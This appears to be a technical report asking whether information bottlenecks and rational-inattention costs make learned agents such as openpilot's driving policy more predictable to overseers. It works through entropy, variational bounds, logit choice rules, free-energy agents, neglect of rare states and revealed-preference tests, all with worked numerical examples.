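# Does limiting what a learned agent attends to make it easier to predict and oversee?

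## The question and the measures it needs

An information bottleneck limits or penalizes the number of bits about the input that reach the part of an agent that makes decisions. A learned agent with a bottleneck uses only a little of what it observes. This might make its behavior more predictable and help the people who oversee it see what its decisions depend on.

Lane keeping, the task of steering a car so that it stays between the painted lines, may need far less information than a camera image contains. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, steers from camera images. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that each image in the version it studied has 3 × 256 × 512 values, or about 3.1 million bits at 8 bits per value. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026)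 lists three critical quantities for lane keeping: the distance to the left boundary, the distance to the right boundary, and the angle between the car's heading and the lane. Storing all three to one part in 256 takes 24 bits.

Comma.ai put a bottleneck into a later version of openpilot, in which one network turns each image into a list of numbers and a smaller network uses the last two seconds of these lists to steer. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, limited the first network's output to roughly 700 bits by adding random noise to it during training. They did this because one of their simulators made new camera views by shifting recorded video to positions the real car never occupied. The shift left visual artifacts that varied with the car's distance from its recorded path, so a network could work out the correct steering from artifacts that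 are absent on real roads. The system trained in this simulator with the limit passed all 24 lane-centring tests in a different simulator, and users took it on 47,047 trips. The experiments compared training methods rather than bottleneck sizes, so these results do not show how much the limit contributed.

People also act on a small fraction of what they sense. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that the human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while behaviour expresses about 10. Other researchers dispute the figure of 10 for the unconscious control of movement. Even if it is right, people are not easy to predict, so the claim that an agent is predictable because it acts on few bits needs checking.

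A policy is the rule that turns an agent's observations so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an action A that takes each value a with probability p(a), the entropy is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a two-way choice that goes the same way nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows S.

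Mutual information is the difference between the two, I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S). It is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about the other, and it is the same in both directions. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) illustrates this with a code that carries I bits about an input. Knowing the code shrinks the set of inputs that could have produced it by a factor of 2 to the power I, so each bit halves the set.

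If an agent's internal code Z carries at most 700 bits about the input X, and the action depends on the input only through Z, then the action also carries at most 700 bits about the input, because processing Z cannot add information about X. Openpilot doesn't meet the second condition for any single code. Its second network reads two seconds of codes, each with its own limit, so the total behind one steering decision can exceed 700 bits.

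### The bottleneck objective

A bottleneck needs some standard for what to keep. Tishby and colleagues take speech as their example. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, yet it keeps all the words. It loses the speaker's voice, which would be the thing to keep if the task were to identify the speaker. They therefore define relevance by a second variable Y, the thing the code should help to predict. In the form that most later work on neural networks uses, the objective is to maximise

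I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X),

where β sets the price of a bit. At β = 0 information is free. At a high enough β the best code is the same for every input and carries nothing. For an imitation learner Y is the expert's action; a reinforcement learner puts expected reward in place of the first term, and economists' models of costly attention charge for information in much the same way.

The information in a code splits into a part that concerns the target and a superfluous part: I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y). In lane keeping, the colour of a parked car is superfluous. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved that a network's error on new data stays close to its training error if the superfluous part is small and the encoder, the part of the network that produces the code, has not absorbed too much detail from its training set. They add that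 there are other ways to control the error. The theorem covers only new data from the same distribution as the training data, so it gives no assurance about changed conditions, which are often what an overseer worries about.

### How a network pays for bits

Two problems make it hard to train a network on this objective directly. If the network is deterministic and its inputs are continuous, the mutual information can be infinite. Computing the mutual information also requires p(z), the distribution of codes averaged over every possible input, which is usually intractable.

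The variational bottleneck of Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, deals with both. For each input x the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, p(z|x), and the code z is a random draw from that curve. A second network predicts the target from z. In place of the unknown p(z), the designer chooses a convenient distribution m(z), typically a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The training penalty is then the right-hand side of

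I(X;Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) || m(z))].

Here E is the average over inputs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. An input therefore adds more to the average the further the distribution of its code is from the default, m(z).

The bound can overstate the bits an agent uses. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that the excess is exactly KL(p(z) || m(z)), the mismatch between the real average distribution of codes and the chosen one. If an encoder ignores the image and always draws z from a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1, its code contains no information about the image, yet the bound with the usual m(z) is about 6.5 bits. Training tends to reduce the mismatch because the penalty includes it, but some can remain. The bound can therefore prove that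 an agent uses little information, but not that it uses a lot.

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Identifying one of ten digits takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and errors rose steeply when the code carried less than that. The network did best when the bound on the information in its code was between 10 and 100 bits. It then misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. So even a well-tuned bottleneck may let through several times as much information as the answer requires.

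Openpilot's version caps the amount of information instead of penalizing it. A number sent with added Gaussian noise can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits, where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At a ratio of 3, each number carries at most one bit, so 700 numbers would carry at most 700 bits.

Hard attention narrows the channel differently. It passes on a few selected parts of the input, such as image patches, and discards the rest, whereas ordinary "soft" attention gives every part some weight. This lets an overseer look at the selected parts. However, the number of parts is a poor guide to the number of bits, since a single colour patch of 8 × 8 pixels holds up to 1,536 bits. The choice of patch can also carry information. If the selecting mechanism has access to the whole image, a choice among 256 positions can pass on up to 8 bits about the discarded parts. *Attentional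 Bottleneck* (2020) combines the two approaches by adding a bottleneck to the attention of a driving network, and reports sparse, readable attention maps with no loss of driving performance.

### What an overseer may want

Someone overseeing an agent may want to predict its actions, to know which inputs those actions depend on, or to know that those inputs are the right ones. A method can achieve one of these goals without achieving the others.

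*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) focuses on forecasting and treats predictability as a precondition for control and safety. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, so a passenger can tell beforehand which trips will go badly, but others follow no simple pattern. The paper's forecasts concern success and safety, because anticipating every step of a capable system may be impractical. This report uses "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well a stated observer with stated knowledge can forecast the agent's actions.

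An observer's impression of how predictable a system is is a poor measure of how well they can predict it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 200 people to use a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, and varied both its explanations and its randomness. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how well people forecast its output. More randomness made the forecasts worse without making the program feel less predictable. A claim that a bottleneck helps oversight should therefore rest on measured forecast accuracy.

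A separate aim, here called legible reliance, is for an overseer to be able to tell correctly which inputs the agent's decisions depend on. A bit count does not show which inputs these are, because it is the same whether the agent uses 24 bits about the lane or 24 bits about the clouds. One common tool is the input gradient, which *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) describes as marking the parts of an input that would affect the output if they changed. The gradient describes the network only near a given input, so a gradient map for one image may not hold for the next.

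The remaining aim, named in that paper's title, is for the agent to rely on the right things. The paper's method trains a network so that its explanations agree with what people know about the task, and that knowledge has to come from outside the network. An overseer who knew exactly what a driving policy relies on would still need to judge whether it should rely on, say, the shadow of a bridge.

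### Three agents and one signal

A small example shows why few bits do not by themselves make an agent predictable. A signal S points left or right with equal probability, and an agent then goes left or right. One agent copies the signal. Another ignores it and flips a fair coin. The last always goes left. Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives

H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A|S).

The uncertainty in the action is the sum of the uncertainty from the state and the uncertainty from the agent's own randomness. The forecasts in the table assume an observer who knows each agent's rule.

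| Agent | Uncertainty in the action | Bits used about the signal | Agent's own randomness | Correct forecasts, signal hidden | Correct forecasts, signal visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the signal | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |
| Always goes left | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |

The coin-flipper and the agent that always goes left both use no information about the signal, but only the second is predictable. A bottleneck limits I(S;A) but not the agent's own randomness. A predictable agent can also perform badly, as the one that always goes left does when it is wrong about the signal half the time. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) likewise separates predictability from reliability, since a failure can be predictable.

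The ranking changes for an observer who also sees the signal. That observer's uncertainty is H(A|S), which is zero for the copier, so the agent that uses the most information is as predictable as the one that never varies. Limiting the information the copier uses can make it harder for this observer to predict. If noise makes the copier follow the signal only nine times in ten, it uses 0.53 bits instead of 1, and the observer's forecasts fall from 100% correct to 90%, while forecasts made without seeing the signal stay at 50%.

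There is better reason to expect that limiting what an agent attends to makes it predictable if the agent never randomises. The uncertainty in its action then equals the bits of information it uses. If such an agent has two actions and uses 0.1 bits, it must take one of them about 98.7% of the time, so an observer who sees nothing can predict its action correctly that often by always guessing the more common one. Designers who add noise in training and switch it off afterwards need to count the bits again, because the encoding can carry more information without the noise.

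Real observers rarely know the rule an agent follows. Schuff and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from too few observations from uncertainty that comes from real randomness. An observer who sees only the actions cannot tell the copier from the coin-flipper, no matter how many actions they see. An observer who also sees the signals can nearly always tell them apart after ten moves, since a coin matches ten signals in a row only once in 1,024 tries on average. A policy that depends on few things may also take fewer examples to learn. The identity does not account for this possible benefit of a bottleneck.

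### Shortcuts

A shortcut is an input feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in the conditions that matter later. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a network trained to sort photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Most landbirds in the training photographs appear in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water, so the network can score well from the background alone. It then tends to fail on a landbird photographed against water. Networks often rely on a shortcut because it is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended feature.

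If bird and background always agreed in training, the network's answer would have the same mutual information with each, so measuring it on those photographs could not show which one the network used. To find out, someone would have to change the background and leave the bird alone. Mutual information also could not show which feature is relevant, because that depends on the task. For someone sorting the photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the shortcut.

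The simulator artifacts in openpilot's training were also a shortcut, and Goff and colleagues added their bottleneck to remove it. But the bottleneck objective penalises every bit equally, whatever it describes, so a bottleneck may favour the shortcut when the background takes fewer bits to encode than the bird.

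## Agents that pay for information: rational inattention and free energy

Well before anyone trained deep networks with a bottleneck, economists worked out how a decision-maker behaves when each bit of information it takes in lowers its payoff by the same amount. Their results show when such an agent is easy to predict and which situations it will overlook.

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a communication channel of finite capacity. Standard economic models often explain slow reactions by adjustment costs, and Sims showed that limited capacity can play a very similar role.

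In the economic theory of rational inattention, an agent decides what to learn and pays for each unit of information. In their review *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) stress that the agent can learn about anything, in any form and to any precision, as long as it pays. Many older models fixed the form of the information in advance.

### The logit rule

Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* applies the theory to a choice among a finite number of actions. The state of the world determines the payoff v_i of each action i, and the agent has only prior beliefs about the state. The agent picks a signal, which can be related to the state in any way, then observes it and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The signal costs λ times the mutual information between signal and state. If the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions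 at a fixed price each, this cost is proportional to the expected number of questions.

An agent that chooses well never pays to distinguish two signals that lead to the same action. Each action therefore goes with a single signal, and the cost becomes λ I(S;A), the price of the information that the action itself carries about the state. Matějka and McKay prove that the best policy then takes action i in state v with probability

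P(i|v) = P_i exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P_j exp(v_j/λ),

where P_i is the share of the time that the agent takes action i, averaged over all states. Without these weights the formula is the multinomial logit, a standard model of how consumers and voters choose. The ordinary logit returns when the options look the same before the agent has learned anything, because the weights are then equal. Otherwise the weights pull the agent towards whatever it usually does, and the pull gets stronger as information gets more expensive.

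Sims originally gave the agent a fixed capacity instead of a price. The same formula holds, with λ standing for the value of a little extra capacity. But when more is at stake, an agent that pays a price looks more carefully, which an agent with a fixed capacity can't do. For the agent that pays a price, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing the price of information by ten.

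The agent makes random mistakes because its signal is noisy. Once it has the signal, it chooses its action without any further randomness. An overseer could therefore predict the action perfectly from the signal, but not from the state alone.

### A choice between two actions

In an example with two states and two actions, the agent earns 1 for matching the action to the state and 0 otherwise, and loses λ for each nat (about 1.44 bits) of information it acquires. If the states are equally likely, the weights are equal and the agent matches the state with probability exp(1/λ) / (1 + exp(1/λ)). This probability is about 0.88 at λ = 0.5 and 0.73 at λ = 1.

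Suppose that one state occurs 80% of the time. The agent then takes the usual action with probability (0.8(1 + k) − 1)/(k − 1), where k = exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.5 this is 0.89. At λ = 1 the formula gives 1.15, which is impossible for a probability, and the best the agent can do is take the usual action every time. This is because gathering information to become more than 73% sure isn't worthwhile at λ = 1, and the agent is already 80% sure before it looks.

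The forecasts in the table assume an observer who knows the agent's policy.

| Odds of the two states | λ | Bits used | Correct in the more common state | Correct in the other state | Correct forecasts, state hidden | Correct forecasts, state visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 88% | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| 50/50 | 1 | 0.16 | 73% | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 80/20 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 98% | 47% | 89% | 89% |
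| 80/20 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

(With even odds, either state can count as the more common one.)

Penalizing information more heavily can make the agent less or more predictable, depending on the odds of the two states. With even odds, an observer who sees the state forecasts the agent's choice correctly 73% of the time, down from 88%. With 80/20 odds, the observer's accuracy rises from 89% to 100%, but only because the agent has stopped checking the state. The agent then gets the rare state wrong every time, and that may be the state an overseer cares about.

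Average accuracy can hide frequent errors in rare cases. At λ = 0.5 the agent is right 88% of the time under both sets of odds, but with 80/20 odds it gets more than half of the rare cases wrong.

Whether the agent neglects the rare state also depends on the payoffs. At λ = 1, it would start looking if the reward for a correct response to that state rose from 1 to more than about 1.26. For a state that occurs 1% of the time, the threshold is about 4.15, and each further tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3. So a modest increase in reward can make an agent attend to a rare hazard, if the designer knows about the hazard and includes it in the payoffs.

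### Options that the agent never considers

The agent in the last row of the table never takes the rare action. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows that considering only some of the available options is a general feature of rational inattention. The agent's prior beliefs and the payoffs determine which options it considers.

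To test whether an action belongs to this set, one can average the ratio exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P_j exp(v_j/λ) over the states. The average is 1 for every action the agent uses and at most 1 for the actions it never uses. For the rare action in the example, the average is 0.8 × exp(−1) + 0.2 × exp(1), or about 0.84, so the agent never uses it.

This could help with oversight, since someone who knows the payoffs, the prior and the penalty on information can list the actions the agent will never take. The list is often long. For example, Maćkowiak and colleagues describe sellers who could charge any price but alternate between a regular price and a sale price.

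The list can change when the agent gets a new option, however. Matějka and McKay give an example with two states, in which a safe option pays ½ in both and a risky option pays 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. If λ = 1 and the first state has a probability of 70%, the agent learns nothing and always takes the safe option. Now add an option that pays 2 in the first state and −2 in the second. Learning about the state is now worthwhile, and the agent takes the new option 69% of the time, the risky option 31% of the time, and the safe option never. An observer would have had no warning of this from the agent's earlier behaviour. Not every new option has this effect. For example, adding an exact copy of an existing option leaves the agent's behaviour essentially unchanged.

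Economists have used the neglect of rare states to explain why people are unprepared for crises. *Lack of preparation for rare events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2018) models agents with limited information who plan for different contingencies. They divide their effort so that the expected loss from a poor plan, multiplied by the contingency's probability, is the same for each contingency. If one contingency is a thousand times rarer than another, the expected loss if it occurs is therefore a thousand times larger.

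*Inattention to Rare Events*, an earlier paper by Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, describes the agents as unprepared for a state when it is improbable, the best action in it is unrelated to the best action in normal times, and each agent gains more from an action when others take it too. The first two conditions also fit many emergencies that a single machine might face. For example, learning to make small steering corrections teaches a driving policy little about when to make an emergency stop.

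Forecasts may also get worse when a neglected event occurs. *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence* (Sundaresan, 2022) finds that it is optimal for agents to ignore sufficiently unlikely events. When one happens, the agents become more uncertain and their beliefs diverge.

The theory also predicts how an agent divides its attention among several quantities. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) applies a standard result from information theory to economic agents. When the quantities vary independently along bell curves and the loss is the squared error, the agent allocates bits to those that vary most and none to those whose variance is below a common cutoff. If three quantities have variances of 16, 4 and ¼ and the cutoff is 1, the agent allocates 2 bits to the first, 1 bit to the second and none to the third. An overseer who knew the variances could work out which input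 the agent ignores. But an input that rarely changes has a low variance, so the agent could ignore a warning light that is nearly always off unless errors about it carry extra weight.

### Free energy and the default policy

A free-energy agent pays for departing from a default policy. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, have the agent choose its action probabilities p to maximise

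E[U] − (1/β) KL(p || p0),

where U is the utility of an action and p0 is the default. The price of information here is 1/β, so a high β means that information is cheap. This is the reverse of the bottleneck objective, where β was itself the price.

The Kullback–Leibler penalty follows from a few assumptions about the penalty for moving from one state of knowledge to another. The penalty for a change depends only on its probability p, less probable changes have larger penalties, and the penalties for successive steps add up. Probabilities of successive steps multiply, and the logarithm turns products into sums, so the penalty must be proportional to −log p. Ortega and Braun compare this with the work needed to compress a gas, and the name "free energy" comes from the matching quantity in physics.

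The best policy multiplies each default probability by an exponential of the utility and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p(a) ∝ p0(a) exp(βU(a)).

At β = 0 the agent follows its default, and as β grows it comes to take the best action every time. Suppose the default takes an action with utility 0 in 90% of cases and an action with utility 1 in the other 10%.

| β | Probability of the second action | Bits of departure from the default | Correct forecasts of the action |
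|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.11 | 77% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0.74 | 50% |
| 3 | 69% | 1.45 | 69% |
| 6 | 98% | 3.10 | 98% |

The agent is hardest to predict in the middle of the table, where its default and its utilities pull in opposite directions about equally. Penalizing information use more heavily improves forecasts only if the default already outweighs the utilities. Even then, the designer needs a predictable default, because with a 50/50 default an agent with β = 0 would be the coin-flipper.

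The bits in this table measure how far the agent's choice departs from its default, and one can think of them as search effort. They don't measure what the agent knows about an input, since there is only one situation and nothing to observe. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe an agent that draws actions at random from its default and accepts each with a probability that rises with the action's utility. In the example, the agent could always accept the second action and accept the first with probability exp(−β). This reproduces the probabilities in the table and takes 2.3 draws on average at β = 1 and 6.9 at β = 3. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among a million options. The search took longer as the agent became more selective, but the number of options made no difference as long as the mix of good and bad ones stayed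 the same.

### What happens when the default adapts

The free-energy model turns into rational inattention when the agent faces many states and can choose its default. Averaged over the states, the charge for departing from the default splits into two parts:

E[KL(p(a|s) || p0(a))] = I(S;A) + KL(p(a) || p0(a)),

where p(a) is the agent's average policy. The last term is the same kind of excess that makes the variational bound overstate the information in a code. It disappears when the default equals the average policy. Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, uses this to describe mutual information as the smallest average divergence that any choice of default can achieve. With the best default, the agent pays only for I(S;A), at a price λ = 1/β. Its default probabilities become the weights P_i, and the solution becomes Matějka and McKay's logit rule.

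The 80/20 example shows how this can eliminate rare actions. With β = 1 and a default that takes the usual action 80% of the time, the agent responds correctly to the rare state 40% of the time and takes the usual action 85% of the time overall. If it keeps adopting its overall rate as the new default and solving the problem again, that rate rises to 89%, then 91%, and eventually 100%, at which point it never responds correctly to the rare state.

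A fixed default prevents this, because the agent never completely rules out an action that has a positive default probability. With a fixed 50/50 default, the agent would respond correctly to the rare state 73% of the time, but it would also get the common state wrong 27% of the time, so its overall accuracy would be lower than if it never looked. Choosing between a fixed and a learned default is therefore partly a safety decision.

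Researchers who study learning use the term policy compression for a limit or penalty on I(S;A), the information that a policy carries about the state. Bhandari cites work by Lai and Gershman (2021) in which an agent under such a penalty behaves randomly and falls back on habits. The habits follow from the logit rule, because a compressed policy distinguishes fewer situations and so repeats its most frequent actions in situations that call for different ones. In the 80/20 case with λ = 0.5, the agent takes the usual action in 53% of rare cases, even though it still acquires some information about the state. Such habits make an agent easy to forecast from its past behaviour while circumstances stay the same, but slow to respond when something unusual happens.

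Bhandari treats a consumer as an information channel with finite capacity and asks how much of standard demand theory still holds. The consumer chooses among affordable bundles of goods with probabilities given by the free-energy rule. The textbook consumer, who always buys the best bundle, is the limit in which capacity is infinite. At any finite capacity, if a price rises slightly and the consumer gets enough money to offset the loss, average purchases change in proportion to how much the consumer's purchases already varied. An observer who records this variation can forecast the direction of the response without knowing what the consumer likes. The result concerns averages, so individual purchases may still be hard to predict. Bhandari argues that the same mathematics applies to a machine with a capacity-limited policy, but doesn't test it on one.

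### Planning ahead and facing an adversary

To plan several steps ahead, an agent needs to put a value on a choice that it has not made yet. A free-energy agent values a choice at

V = (1/β) log Σ p0(a) exp(βU(a)),

which economists call its certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that is worth as much as the uncertain choice. For the two actions in the free-energy table, V is 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.36 at β = 3. As β approaches zero, V approaches the average utility under the default, which is 0.1. A very large β gives the utility of the best action, and a very large negative β gives that of the worst.

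Ortega and colleagues extend the theory to sequences of decisions. The agent works backwards from the end of a decision tree, replacing each choice with its certainty equivalent. Different values of β can represent different kinds of environment. A dice roll has β = 0 because nobody controls the outcome, while an opponent who always does the most harm has a β of minus infinity. Planning methods such as minimax, which assumes an opponent's worst possible reply, are therefore special cases. To forecast such a planner, an observer has to know the planner's goals and how much it trusts its environment.

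Ortega and Lee (2014) show in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that even a single free-energy decision is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses its probabilities, and the adversary then subtracts an amount C(a) from the utility of each action a. The adversary incurs a penalty that rises exponentially with these amounts, which keeps them from growing without limit. It does best by subtracting the most from the actions whose probabilities the agent has raised furthest above their defaults.

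In the example with β = 1, the adversary subtracts 0.84 from the value of the second action and adds 0.16 to the value of the first. Both are then worth 0.16, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Ortega and Lee prove that the adversary always leaves the agent indifferent in this way, and they interpret the agent's randomness as protection against an environment that reacts to what it does. The same randomness limits how well an overseer can forecast the agent, but removing it may leave an agent that has real opponents less protected against them.

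### Objections to the Shannon cost

All these results depend on Claude Shannon's measure of information, which ignores how similar two states look. Walker-Jones (2019), in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, gives the example of a screen with 100 balls, each red or blue. A person can accept a prize worth y if most of the balls are blue and −y if most are red, or reject it and get nothing. The number of red balls is equally likely to be 40, 49, 51 or 60.

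Under the Shannon cost, the person is just as likely to accept with 49 red balls as with 40, because the payoffs are the same and information that distinguishes the two cases would add cost without benefit. If y equals λ, the person accepts 73% of the time in both. But it is surely harder to tell 49 from 51 than 40 from 60, and Walker-Jones cites experiments by Dean and Neligh in which people's choices depended on how close the numbers were. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy identify the key assumption of the Shannon model as the one that makes similarity between cases irrelevant.

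Walker-Jones proposes a cost that lets some distinctions be harder to learn than others. For example, an investor may find it easier to learn about a local business than about an equally good foreign one, and so may respond more to news about the local one. Someone who assumed the Shannon cost would misread this as a difference in how good or bad the businesses can be, which is a problem when inferring preferences from behaviour. An overseer who made the same assumption about a vision system could be too confident in forecasts of its behaviour on borderline images.

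The Shannon cost also fixes how strongly an agent responds to incentives. If an action's payoff in one state rises by λ, the odds of that action in that state rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, after accounting for changes in the agent's average behaviour. Csaba points out that this factor is the same whether the action was ahead by one dollar or by a million. Csaba's more general cost relaxes this restriction and also allows an agent to become certain about something that affects its payoffs, which an agent in the Shannon model never does. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, start from small steps that each move some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Many cost functions, including the Kullback–Leibler cost, rise with every such step.

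For legible reliance, the more serious problem is that a bit count doesn't identify the inputs an agent uses, and measuring the inputs one at a time may not either. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, considers someone choosing health insurance, who may be unsure both about what the plans cover and about their own future health. Suppose there is an equal chance that plan 1 covers hospital stays and plan 2 covers medicines, or the reverse. The buyer is equally likely to need either kind of cover, and an adviser who knows everything recommends plan 1. The recommendation carries one bit about the whole situation. It reveals that plan 1 matches the buyer's need, but by itself it reveals neither which kind of cover the buyer needs nor which kind plan 1 provides.

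In a case like this, the recommendation has zero mutual information with the buyer's health and zero with the plan's cover. An overseer who measured each input separately would conclude that the adviser uses neither, when it needs both. Changing one input while holding the other fixed would reveal the dependence, because the recommendation would switch every time.

Engh's solution is to charge for the two kinds of learning separately. The agent pays ηλ per nat for making the options it chooses differ from the mix on offer, and λ per nat for making its choices depend on the state. The probability of choosing an option x in state θ is then proportional to

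φ(x)^η p(x)^(1−η) exp(u(x,θ)/λ),

where φ(x) is the option's share of the mix on offer, p(x) is how often the agent chooses it on average, and u(x,θ) is its utility. At η = 0 this is Matějka and McKay's rule, and at η = 1 it is Ortega and Braun's rule with φ as a fixed default. Engh shows how to estimate η from the way people's choices shift when a new product appears, which would indicate whether they have more trouble identifying the options or their own circumstances.

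The value of η also determines whether an agent can rule out an action. In the 80/20 example with λ = 1 and equal numbers of both options on offer, the agent responds correctly to the rare state 0% of the time at η = 0, 62% at η = ½ and 73% at η = 1. Whenever η is above zero, the agent has some chance of choosing every option on offer, even one that is worse than another in every state, because the information cost of always avoiding it would be too high. A forecast that an agent will never take a given action therefore depends on which information cost describes that agent.

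## Inferring attention and goals from behaviour: YouTube commenters and a simulated manager

To predict what a rationally inattentive agent will do, an observer needs to know the agent's goals and how much utility it loses by acquiring information. The overseer of a trained network may know neither and have to infer both from the network's choices.

Choices in a single situation are rarely enough to show both what an agent values and what it attends to. Suppose an agent faces two states with 80/20 odds and always takes the action suited to the common one. It may value a correct response to the rare state, but not enough to check which state it is in. This happens when a correct response is worth 1 and each nat of information subtracts 1 from the payoff. Or it may gain nothing from responding correctly to the rare state. Making information easier to get would help only the first kind of agent.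 To find out which kind it is, the overseer could make the two states equally common. The first kind would start checking and respond correctly 73% of the time, while the second would keep taking the same action.

### The revealed-preference test

In economics, a revealed-preference test checks whether any goal could explain a set of choices. Caplin and Dean devised one in 2015 for agents that weigh the benefit of attending to something against the effort it takes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses their test for inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates an agent's reward from its behaviour. Classical methods assume that the agent is maximizing some reward, but Caplin and Dean's test first checks whether it is.

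The observer watches the agent in several decision problems where the possible states and their probabilities stay the same but the payoffs differ, and records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The observer knows the true state but never sees the agent's signal.

One condition concerns actions. If the agent takes action a, then for every alternative b

Σ_x p(x|a) [u(x,a) − u(x,b)] ≥ 0,

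where p(x|a) is the probability of state x when the agent takes a, and u is the payoff. In other words, the agent could not do better on average by replacing every a with b.

The other condition concerns attention. Let G(j,k) be the highest average payoff the agent could get in problem k with the information that its choices in problem j reveal, and let K_j be the cost of that information. An agent that chooses its attention well in both problems satisfies

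G(1,1) − K₁ ≥ G(2,1) − K₂ and G(2,2) − K₂ ≥ G(1,2) − K₁.

Adding these cancels the costs:

G(1,1) + G(2,2) ≥ G(2,1) + G(1,2).

So the agent can't raise its total payoff by swapping what it learned between the two problems. With more problems, the same must hold for every cycle of swaps. The observer doesn't need to know the costs, but has to assume that the same information costs the same in every problem. Caplin and Dean proved that a rationally inattentive agent could have made a set of choices if and only if some payoffs satisfy both conditions.

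*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment by Dean and Neligh. People looked at 100 balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to their chance of winning a cash prize. Average accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%.

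If people had swapped their attention between the 5-point and 40-point problems, they would have gained 0.2 points in the first and lost 1.6 in the second. The swap would have lowered their total, so their choices fit costly attention but not the fixed capacity that Sims originally assumed. With a fixed capacity, people could have used their 40-point attention in the 5-point problem with no extra effort, and would have earned more.

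Caplin and colleagues rejected fixed capacity in three of the five tasks they re-examined, all except judging angles and counting correct equations. Costly attention didn't fit perfectly either. Average choices in two tasks violated its condition on cycles, though they don't report whether chance could explain this. Where attention does respond to rewards, an agent's performance at low stakes is a poor guide to what it can notice at high stakes.

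### Why the test leaves many answers

Suppose two machines inspect parts, half of which are faulty. Machine A gains 1 from a correct decision and loses 0.5 for each nat of information it uses. Machine B gains 2 from a correct decision and loses 1 per nat. Under the logit rule, accuracy here depends only on the gain from a correct decision divided by the penalty per nat, so the machines behave identically. An observer then adds a bonus worth 1 to either machine for each correct decision.

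| Machine | Value of a correct decision | Price per nat | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 98% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 88% | 95% |

The bonus separates the machines because it adds more to A's gain from being right, relative to A's penalty for using information. If the observer knows that the penalty is proportional to mutual information, they can use the two accuracies to work out both the value of being right and the penalty per unit of information.

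The general test doesn't assume any particular form for the attention cost, so its answer is much less definite. Let v be the unknown value that machine A places on a correct decision. Without the bonus, A didn't use the extra attention needed to raise its accuracy by 10 percentage points, so that attention costs at least 0.10v. With the bonus it did, so the cost is at most 0.10(v + 1). If v is 1, the extra attention costs between 0.10 and 0.20, and if v is 2, it costs between 0.20 and 0.30. Any v from zero upwards fits some attention cost, so the observer can't tell from A's choices whether v and the attention cost are both low or both high.

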